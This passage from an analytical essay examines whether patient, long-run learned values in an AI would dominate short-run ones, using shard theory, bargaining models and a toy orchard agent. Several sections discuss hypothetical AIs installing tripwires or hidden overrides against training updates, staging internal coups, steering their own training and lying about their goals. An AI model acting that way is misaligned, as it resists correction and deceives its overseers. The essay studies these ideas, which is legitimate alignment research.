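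The short-run value's stake also grows as the transfer approaches. By step 20 the stream is worth 1 to it, so it has a strong reason to reverse the measure. Cancelling the pickers might achieve little, since the agent could hire others when the fruit ripened. The long-run value therefore needs a measure that is easy to carry out now and hard to undo later.

### Keeping a rival inactive

Shard theory has a version of this argument that works through reinforcement. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarised the theory in 2022 as nine theses, which *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists. One is that "agentic shards will seize power". An agentic shard pursues a specific goal strategically in every context.

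In Chan's example, a health shard steers a person away from a sweet shop, so the sweets shard never activates. Nothing then reinforces the sweets shard, while successful plans keep reinforcing the health shard. Chan adds that training often includes some pressure to remove unneeded circuits, which would speed up the sweets shard's decline.

Chan also sketches a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the two shards start with equal scores, and each success adds 0.1 to the health shard's score. The chance that the agent follows the sweets shard falls from 50% to 12% after 20 successes, and to less than 1% after 50.

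This toy model probably exaggerates the effect, because its two shards compete in every situation. A shard that is active only in sweet shops might stay just as strong, since someone who never enters one has no chance to unlearn the habit. Also, once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, the health shard can keep its rival inactive but can no longer weaken it through reinforcement.

The sweets shard might be unable to oppose the detour even if it gave weight to the future. *Shard Theory* explains that shards can share the circuits that detect features of the world, or each can have its own. A shard that relies on its own detectors influences behaviour only once it is active. If nothing about choosing a route activates the sweets shard, it has no influence on the choice, however little it discounts the future. The outcome then depends on which shards are active when the agent plans.

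*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that goals tied to particular contexts are unstable in capable agents. Someone who goes after ice cream whenever they see it will be worse at other things, and will try to correct this once they notice. Someone who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday at having passed up free money, and will try to stop it happening again. Gillen thinks long-term goals create an incentive to combine or remove such goals. In the money example, though, the desire for money may have the advantage because it is active more often, which gives the person six days a week to plan against Tuesday's indifference.

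### How a short-run value might survive

Many people keep drinking for years despite the hangovers. The commenter who gave the party example suggests that the motive to drink is hard to suppress completely, that social cues and advertising keep reinforcing it, and that it may not be entirely short-sighted.

The short-run value may also control the agent at the decisive moment, as the urge to drink does in Ainslie's account. It may even be in control when the long-run value tries to act. If cancelling the pickers also meant leaving today's ripe fruit on the trees, the fruit value would resist that immediate loss at full strength. The tree value has to act while its rival is inactive, or find a measure that takes almost nothing from its rival today.

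Permanently suppressing the short-run value can take more effort than it is worth, even for a patient long-run value. Suppose suppression takes a fixed amount of effort at every step, starting now. A patient value gives this future effort nearly full weight, just as it does future gains. At a discount factor of 0.99, effort equivalent to a loss of 0.082 per step forever amounts to a loss of 8.2 now, which cancels the whole gain from the stream. If the effort secures only half the stream, the break-even level falls to 0.041 per step.

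The surroundings can keep a short-run value from ever being fully suppressed. Suppose the short-run value starts with a strength of 1, the long-run value removes 10% of its remaining strength at every step, and the surroundings add back 0.05. Its strength then levels off at 0.5. If the long-run value doubles its effort and removes 20% at every step, the strength still levels off at 0.25. An orchard restores the fruit value in this way whenever a harvest brings a reward. The British shoppers' yearly swings fit a lasting conflict of this kind better than a final victory.

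A long-run value can also come to support a short-run motive. The commenter suggests that people may make partying part of their identity and social image. A person known for giving good parties has a long-run reason to keep giving them. Suppose this concern for identity has a discount factor of 0.99 and would lose only 0.02 per step if the drinking stopped at step 20. The present value of that loss is 1.6, about 13 times the short-run motive's own stake. The conflict is then partly between two patient values, so patience alone can't settle it.

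### Patience without foresight

Weakening a rival in advance also takes skill. A low discount rate gives a value a reason to plan, but not the ability to forecast accurately or plan well. The tree value might be little more than a learned reluctance to damage branches. A value with steep discounting could still be good at planning over short periods. For example, a motive to drink might lead someone to spend the afternoon arranging the evening's party.

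Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the long-run value's advantage. If its measure has only a one in ten chance of working, the stream is still worth 0.82 to it, about seven times what the whole stream is worth to the short-run value. But the long-run value has no reason to act if it can't tell a measure that would weaken the short-run value from one that would strengthen the short-run value equally.

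Training may also give short-run habits an early advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that an AI trained on a task might first learn reflexes and only later develop a planning module on top of them. The module would initially be worse than the reflexes at most things, and the system would need a policy for when to rely on each. If training rewards whatever works best at the time, that policy should favour the reflexes at first.

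Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a hypothetical account of how to train an AI that values diamonds, describes a similarly vulnerable period. The AI first learns to value diamonds, and the training has to preserve this value until the AI is reflective and smart enough to manage changes in its own values and lock this one in. A long-run value that arises early may therefore need outside help to last until the AI can protect it.

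A value may need less foresight to defend itself than to attack another. In an example from *peligrietzer's Shortform*, someone takes ketamine before studying mathematics. The experience directly reinforces doing it again, but it also teaches the person that doing so has implications an already powerful shard opposes. The person ends up disinclined to repeat it, without any complicated reflection.

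Short-run shards might protect themselves in the same way. If earlier promises to stay sober led to miserable evenings, the thought of making another could become unpleasant. The person would feel that discomfort immediately, so steep discounting wouldn't reduce it. A well-established short-run shard could then block measures against it without valuing the distant future.

### Takeover or merger

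Chan agrees that, to the extent shard theory is right, an agent's shards should on average become more agentic as the agent becomes more coherent. He is undecided about how this would happen. One shard might seize power from the others, or the shards might merge and reconcile their aims. He also doubts that shards are the right level for analysing an agent, partly because the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

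Turner's replies to Chan concerned a different thesis, about whether trained agents end up pursuing reward. Another reader questioned whether shards would survive once a more agentic component had won. A commenter answered that the systems an agent uses to plan and evaluate are made of shards, so making the agent more coherent wouldn't remove them. On this view, the shards together produce a coherent planner, and its existence doesn't mean that one shard has defeated the rest.

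*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* leaves open whether shard theory is meant to hold after agentic shards take control or only to describe an earlier stage. One contributor to the discussion thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects smarter systems to pursue whichever goal or collection of goals wins a complex competition. Such a collection could still include short-run goals.

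An experimenter could test for the difference by offering the orchard agent ripe fruit that it can pick without harming or helping the trees. The agent should pick the fruit if the two values have merged, but it would have no reason to if the tree value has taken over completely.

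## Whether learned values can refuse, commit and enforce a deal

Values that merge still need terms, and patience can influence those terms only if the values can bargain. To bargain, each value must be able to reject a plan, lose something while there is no agreement, have some idea of how the other will respond, and have some assurance that the other will keep its side of the deal. Nobody appears to have tested these conditions on the values inside a trained network, so the evidence is limited to theory and informed guesses.

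### Refusing a plan

A party in Rubinstein's model refuses a share that is better than nothing because it expects more later. Suppose a planner adds up the shards' bids for each plan, takes the plan with the highest total, and does nothing if every total is negative. A shard that bids against a plan it opposes is doing something simpler than Rubinstein's party, since it only pushes the planner away from that plan.

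| Plan | Tree value's bid | Fruit value's bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune hard | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Pick everything | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| Prune half the trees, then pick | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Prune a few branches, then pick | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each value can stop the other's favourite plan. The planner then settles on pruning half the trees, and neither value has to wait.

To get the compromise it prefers, the fruit value would have to bid against a plan that serves it. If it bid −1 for pruning half the trees, that plan's total would fall to 3 and pruning a few branches would win at once. The tree value could respond by bidding −6 for pruning a few branches, and the fruit value could then bid −6 for pruning half the trees. Every total would then be negative, so the agent would do nothing, and only then would it matter which value would lose less by waiting.

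A shard without foresight would refuse strategically only if training had taught it to oppose plans that are good for it. Reinforcement would have to link its opposition to a better plan that came later, which gets harder the longer the stand-off lasts. Strategic refusal therefore seems more likely in values that can plan.

Real vetoes might show in an agent's behaviour. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) discusses an agent that won't swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, or the reverse. It can be modelled as two subagents with different tastes, each able to veto a swap. A planner that adds up bids would either prefer one of the pizzas or be exactly indifferent, in which case a tiny bonus would decide its choice. An experimenter could offer the orchard agent a small bonus for switching from one plan to another, and later the same bonus for switching back. If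 it refused both times, its values might have vetoes, but a tendency to stick with the current plan would cause the same refusals.

### While there is no deal

Patience gives a value bargaining power only if delay hurts the other value. In many simulated training environments, the next step begins only after the agent has acted, so fruit doesn't rot while the agent deliberates. The fruit value can then wait as easily as the tree value, however steeply it discounts the future.

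Patience also matters less if the agent keeps acting on its habits during the disagreement, or if an outside event, such as a frost that ruins the crop, could remove the chance to agree. The patience thesis fits best when the agent does nothing during the disagreement, the fruit is rotting, and such an event is unlikely.

The terms can also change depending on what the planner thinks about in the meantime. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats thinking as part of a bargaining strategy. In its example, two delivery companies each need short routes for their vehicles, a problem too hard to solve perfectly. They could save mileage by pooling their vehicles and deliveries. Until a deadline, each company's computer can work on its own routes, the other's routes or the joint routes. One company then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, both use the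 routes they have worked out for themselves.

A company that knows it won't make the offer should work only on its own routes, because better routes raise the lowest offer it will accept. If progress is predictable, the company that will make the offer should spend all its time on either its own routes or the joint routes. It should choose the joint routes if their value, minus what the other company could get alone, is more than it could get alone. If progress is uncertain, it may do best to switch between the two several times. If neither company knows who will make the offer, there may be no equilibrium in which both have a fixed plan for their time.

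Suppose ten steps of thought can produce a separate plan worth 30 to the tree value, a separate plan worth 40 to the fruit value, or a joint plan worth 100. If the tree value will make the offer, the fruit value works on its own plan. The tree value works on the joint plan, offers the fruit value 40 and keeps 60. If the fruit value's own plan could reach 80, a deal would leave the tree value with only 20. The tree value would work on its own plan, worth 30, and there would be no deal.

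Discounting plays no part in this model. A party gains by improving its fallback quickly, not by being willing to wait.

Each delivery company has its own computer, but the orchard agent's values share one planner. A step of thought used on the fruit value's fallback can't be used on the tree value's, so the values would compete for planning time before they competed over actions. This probably favours short-run values, because picking ripe fruit takes much less planning than scheduling the next ten years of pruning. If the agent had to act after two steps of thought, the fruit value might already have its full 40, while the tree value would have 6 if its plan improved at a steady rate.

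### What the values know about each other

Turner guesses that even the most advanced shards won't have private models of the world, but admits to knowing little about how advanced shards would behave. If the guess is right, the values would share one world model, and none would have a forecast that is unavailable to the others. If that model also covers the agent's own values, information about how much each value loses by waiting would be available to the others too.

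This would suit the patience thesis, because Rubinstein's result assumes that the parties know each other's discount factors. In the experiments with students, patience had its clearest effect when both sides knew who would wait longer for payment.

One reply to Turner is that different human motives seem to draw on partly separate knowledge. People who are upset remember bad events more easily, and a change of mood also changes which motives are active. The memory that juice tasted sweet is a small model of the world, closely tied to the desire for juice and only loosely to the habit of saying thank you.

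Private knowledge makes it possible to bluff. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume a small chance that each party is obstinate, always demanding a fixed share and refusing anything less. A flexible party can pretend to be obstinate. If it reveals that it is flexible while the other may still be obstinate, it has to give in almost immediately. Both parties therefore hold out, each hoping the other will give in first.

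Suppose the orchard agent's two values both demand 60% of control. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the demands of the long-run and short-run values, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ their discount rates. If the short-run value gave in, it would get 1 − a₁, so each month of holding out costs it about r₂(1 − a₁). If the long-run value gave in instead, the short-run value would gain an extra a₁ + a₂ − 1. The short-run value is indifferent between holding out and giving in if the long-run value gives in at the rate

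λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).

This rate is about 21% a month. By the same reasoning, the short-run value gives in at only about 2% a month, because the long-run value needs less encouragement to wait.

The higher rate strengthens the long-run value. If it were flexible, it would probably give in fairly soon, so each month of holding out makes it look more obstinate. Suppose each value starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate. The long-run value could prove its obstinacy in about 22 months, and the short-run value in about 229. In equilibrium, both values have to finish proving their obstinacy at the same moment, since a flexible party would give in once it knew its opponent never would. To make up the difference, the short-run value gives in at the start with a probability of about 98%.

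As the chance of obstinacy shrinks towards zero for both sides, delay disappears. If the parties can also choose from a wide range of demands, each one's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. The long-run value gets about 91%, as in Rubinstein's model with short rounds. Abreu and Gul also show that who makes offers, and when, stops mattering as long as both sides can make offers often. The patience result can therefore hold despite some uncertainty about the other party.

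People do bluff in this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer put obstinate bargainers into a laboratory version of the model and found that participants imitated them. They also found signs that some participants gave way to the obstinate bargainers in their opening demands.

The result is very different if only one side might be obstinate. Levin (2006, *Bargaining and Reputation*) notes that if only one party can build a reputation, and it is patient or moves are frequent, its reputation tends to determine the outcome. In Abreu and Gul's model, a party known to be flexible gets little more than its possibly obstinate opponent is willing to leave it, if offers are frequent enough.

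A shard that is close to a reflex makes the same bid whatever happens, much like an obstinate bargainer, so it doesn't need to bluff. If the tree value has a 1% chance of being obstinate, the fruit value's chance has to exceed about 64% before the tree value becomes the weaker side. If the tree value's chance is one in a million, the threshold falls to about 27%. A simple fruit habit might easily pass either threshold.

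Shared knowledge would keep a flexible value from being mistaken for a reflex, but a real reflex would still be inflexible. If the fruit reflex can block every plan that gives it less than 60%, the tree value can get at most 40%, however patient it is. But if the reflex can only bid on plans, the planner can outweigh its bid.

### Holding a value to its promise

No outside court can punish one of an agent's values for breaking a deal with another. This matters most to the long-run value, because it gives up control early in exchange for control it receives only years later.

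An agent that can modify itself might build in a way to enforce deals among its values. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by Turner, describes a hypothetical AI that values diamonds and realises that further training could change its values. It might install tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself after certain changes, limit how strongly each shard can activate, or give itself a hidden way to override training updates. In the orchard agent, a limit on the fruit value's strength could hold that value to a promise to give up control later.

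The same powers could help a value break a deal. Turner imagines an "internal coup", in which some shards bid for a quick self-modification that shifts the balance between shards. A shard that had little influence during training might also become more active once the AI is in use. Suppose the orchard agent limits the fruit value's strength in winter, when that value is inactive. If the agent can still modify itself at harvest time, the fruit value can bid to remove the limit, so self-modification is a reliable commitment only if it is hard to reverse.

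Further training can change the values that made a deal without their consent. Suppose the two values agree to share control equally, and each later update raises the fruit value's weight by 1% relative to the tree value's. After 100 updates, the tree value's share has fallen to 27%, although neither value has broken the agreement. If training rewarded long-run planning, the tree value's share would rise instead.

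Ngo expects AIs to gain some influence over their own training in the long run. *Coalitional agency* suggests that they might select or create their training data, or persuade people to change the training. They might also choose what to try, or even what to think about, so that the updates favour certain goals. A value that could do this could enforce deals with other values, but it could also weaken them. Long-run values are probably better suited to this kind of planning, but a value can only influence these choices if it is active when the agent makes them.

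### The values handshake

Turner's story about diamonds ends with an agreement among the AI's shards, which by then include ones for diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval. The diamond shard has one part for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them. In some situations, the part for looking makes the AI go to see nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. The AI could have acquired the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards.

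Both parts can gain if the AI modifies itself to avoid such mistakes. Turner calls the resulting agreement a "values handshake", in which the shards active at the time settle on one consistent set of goals that applies in every situation from then on.

The diamond example is an easy case, because the AI only has to do two things in a different order. In the orchard, hard pruning reduces this year's crop, so the values would also have to decide how much each gives up. The story has no rule for this. It gives the greatest influence to the shards that are strongest and best able to reflect, and their strength comes largely from training. Timing also matters, because if the orchard agent reached its handshake in winter, with only the tree value active, the fruit value might have no influence on goals that would then apply at every harvest.

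The AI safety researcher Nate Soares doubts that the AI in Turner's story would end up wanting diamonds, partly because he thinks training it to think well would also give it many unrelated goals. He also thinks the diamond goal itself might break up into an interest in glittering things or in being near diamonds.

Soares also argues that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about people nearby. Similarly, someone may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling a quiet unease about it, and we can't tell from the loudness of the enjoyment which feeling would survive reflection.

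Turner replies that an AI guided mainly by diamonds wouldn't adopt new goals if it expected them to lead to fewer diamonds. A shard's strength in one situation is only weak evidence that it will survive, because it also has to be active while the agent reflects and in many other situations. Turner also expects shards to trade with each other. If one kind of comet were better for making diamonds and another for staples, a diamond shard and a staple shard could each take the kind that suited it.

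Another participant in the discussion expects the shards most closely tied to reflection, such as a drive to do science or seek power, to gain the most. An urge to eat ice cream on sight might become just another fact about the agent that the reflective shards plan around. Long-run values could benefit from this, since they have more reason to plan. But their advantage would come from taking part in reflection rather than from outwaiting other values.

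### Why later selves might keep earlier bargains

Ngo's 2024 proposal, which *Coalitional agency* calls the coalitional frame, gives bargaining a larger role. The agent has a drive to simplify and unify its goals, and this drive bargains with the goals. The frame also allows for binding agreements between goals, which outside incentives can make easier or harder.

Ngo notes that a later self may have strong reasons to break an earlier self's promises, especially if the earlier self was badly mistaken and the promises turn out to be burdensome. The earlier self may also not have been sophisticated enough to predict whether the later self would keep them.

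Ngo's tentative solution relies on the symmetry between an agent's past and future selves. An agent that breaks its past selves' promises has little reason to expect its future selves to keep the promises it makes. Since all of these selves benefit from trusting one another, many agents might settle on keeping their word. Ngo leaves open whether such a stable habit exists.

The argument from symmetry works better for patient values if values judge trust by its future benefits. Suppose a value loses 1 unit now by keeping a promise, but gains 0.1 units per step from continued trust, starting at the next step. If one breach would destroy trust for good, continued trust is worth 9.9 to the long-run value and 0.9 to the short-run value, so the long-run value keeps its promise and the short-run value breaks it. When the two trade early control for late control, the long-run value has to rely on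 the short-run value's promise, which is the one symmetry supports least.

A habit of keeping promises can also protect simple values against more patient ones. Ngo suggests that even "dumb" subagents could keep significant influence as others become highly intelligent, because the "dumb" ones secured it earlier. Childhood goals still influence adults in this way. Ngo also thinks that a later self can usually honour the wishes of past selves with little sacrifice, because it knows more and has more resources.

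How much a more patient value gives up by honouring an earlier deal depends on what the deal promised. Suppose an early fruit value secured ten crates of fruit a year. That is half the crop if the orchard produces 20 crates, but only 1% if it later produces 1,000, so a more patient value might honour the deal indefinitely. If the early value had secured half of all future fruit, the share given up would never shrink, and the pressure to break the deal would grow with the orchard.

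An early deal may also stop making sense as the agent learns. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is for their soul to reach heaven. If the believer later concluded that souls and heaven don't exist, they might drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while alive. A value could likewise lose the influence it gained in an early deal if the agent stopped believing that the valued thing exists.

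People outside the agent might also help enforce a deal. Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with humans could gain influence because it could warn them about the other subagents, even if it never did. This advantage would depend on what the overseers wanted. If they rewarded this season's harvest, the threat of warning them would strengthen the fruit value.

### Merging into one utility maximiser

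Ideal bargainers might not remain separate. A common view in economics and AI theory is that they would merge into a single utility maximiser, an agent that scores every outcome on one scale and aims for the highest expected score. Wentworth and Lorell use pizza toppings to show why. They imagine that they have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the three toppings in between:

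| | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's score | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| David's score | 3 | 2 | 1 |

John and David start with one pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it, which either can veto. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a result, they may get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

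John and David could agree, before any offers arrive, that John will give up his veto with some probability and David his with another. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If this replaces mushroom with pepperoni one time in ten, each gains 0.1 points on average. They have a reason to keep giving up vetoes until no such gains remain, at which point their joint choices are those of a single utility maximiser.

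*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges gaps in its argument. The parties may disagree about which offers will come, or their bargaining may break down. The basic version also treats the parties as short-sighted when they judge a swap but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This could make sense if a designer or a training process arranged the contract for them. If the value of an option changes over time, the parties would need to agree on a policy for future choices, not just a fixed ranking. Values with different discount factors would also need such a policy.

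Ngo developed the coalitional frame in 2025, partly as an answer to this view. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and merge into an agent that maximises a weighted average of their scores. Whoever has more weight gets all the cake. If their weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give all the cake to one of them. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

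One critic replied that Alice should happily accept slightly more than twice as much cake in half of possible situations and none in the others. The merged agent could therefore give all the cake to whichever of the two was easier to supply. Ngo answered that this would reward both for exaggerating how hard they were to supply. Whoever learned they would get no more cake would also want to leave the deal.

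Another critic argued that a merger should leave no possible gain for both parties unused, and that an agent maximising a weighted sum of their scores achieves this. Ngo replied that such an agent may require one party to hand the other complete power. The party with power then has little reason to keep considering the other's interests. Parties that don't trust each other may therefore each keep some control even if this wastes some of the possible gains, much as democracies accept inefficiency for similar reasons.

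Better verification might reduce the need for trust. Two AIs could together supervise the building of a replacement for one of them and check that it ran the promised program. The old AI would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo thinks this works only if the program states its goals explicitly, which a neural network doesn't do. An AI could also lie about its goals to get better terms, then change itself to make the lie true.

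Ngo therefore proposes that subagents bargain over a way of making decisions, and choose one that is in each subagent's interest to follow. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose a piece. The subagents could also give each one sole responsibility for one kind of decision. In the orchard agent, the tree value could decide when to prune and the fruit value when to pick. Each would control its own decisions directly, without relying on a promise, even in situations that neither had foreseen. Patience could still influence how they divided the decisions, but the long-run value would no longer depend on the other making a concession years later.

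### Weight that doesn't come from patience

Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo, has described an internal bargain in which patience has no role. Two thirds of an agent want to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The agent chooses the Nash bargaining solution, with these fractions as weights. If *x* is the share of time for saving the world, it maximises

x^(2/3) · (1 − x)^(1/3),

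which gives x = 2/3. The weights are there from the start, and the model doesn't explain where they come from.

Garrabrant then supposes that the agent could be in any of five worlds, where an hour of effort does one, two, three, four or five units of good. If the wish to play games counts as a single party across all five, the agent spends all its time on games in the two worlds where effort does least good, and all its time on saving the world in the other three. But games played in one world do nothing to satisfy the wish to play in another. If the wish in each world counts as a separate party with a weight of 1/15, the agent spends 0%, 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% of its time on saving the world, going from the world where effort does least good to the one where it does most, and the rest on games.

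Under the same method, the orchard agent's patience has no effect on a permanent division of control. A share *x* forever is worth 100x to the tree value, and the remaining share is worth 10(1 − x) to the fruit value. Multiplying one party's payoffs by a constant doesn't change the Nash solution, so the 100 and the 10 don't affect the split. With equal weights, each value gets half. With weights of two thirds and one third, the tree value gets two thirds, and it would get the same share if its discount factor were 0.90.

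Rubinstein's model with very short rounds gives the same formula, but the discount rates determine the weights, which are about 91% and 9%. The patience thesis is therefore partly a claim about where the weights come from. They might instead come from reinforcement, early deals or context. *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* mentions another possible source, the confidence attached to a preference.

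| Condition | State in a learned agent | Effect on the patient value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a plan that is better than nothing | Unknown; shard theory describes bids, not refusals | Helps if both values can do it; otherwise waiting gives no power |
| Losses while there is no deal | Depend on whether the world waits, habits continue or the opportunity may disappear | Help if the agent stands idle at little risk; hurt if habits serve the short-run value |
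| Thinking time for a fallback | The values share one planner | Probably hurts, since long-run plans take more thought |
| Knowledge of the other value | Shared, if Turner's guess is right | Helps against a value that can plan, but not against a reflex |
| Obstinacy | Natural in simple habits | Hurts if the habit can block plans |
| Commitment by self-modification | Hypothetical | Helps if changes are hard to reverse; hurts if a rival can undo them |
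| A habit of keeping promises | Speculative | Helps secure late control, but also protects simple values that gained influence early |
| Further training | Can change the values without their consent | Helps or hurts, depending on what training rewards |
| Weights from other sources | Possible through reinforcement, early deals or context | Can outweigh patience or make it irrelevant |
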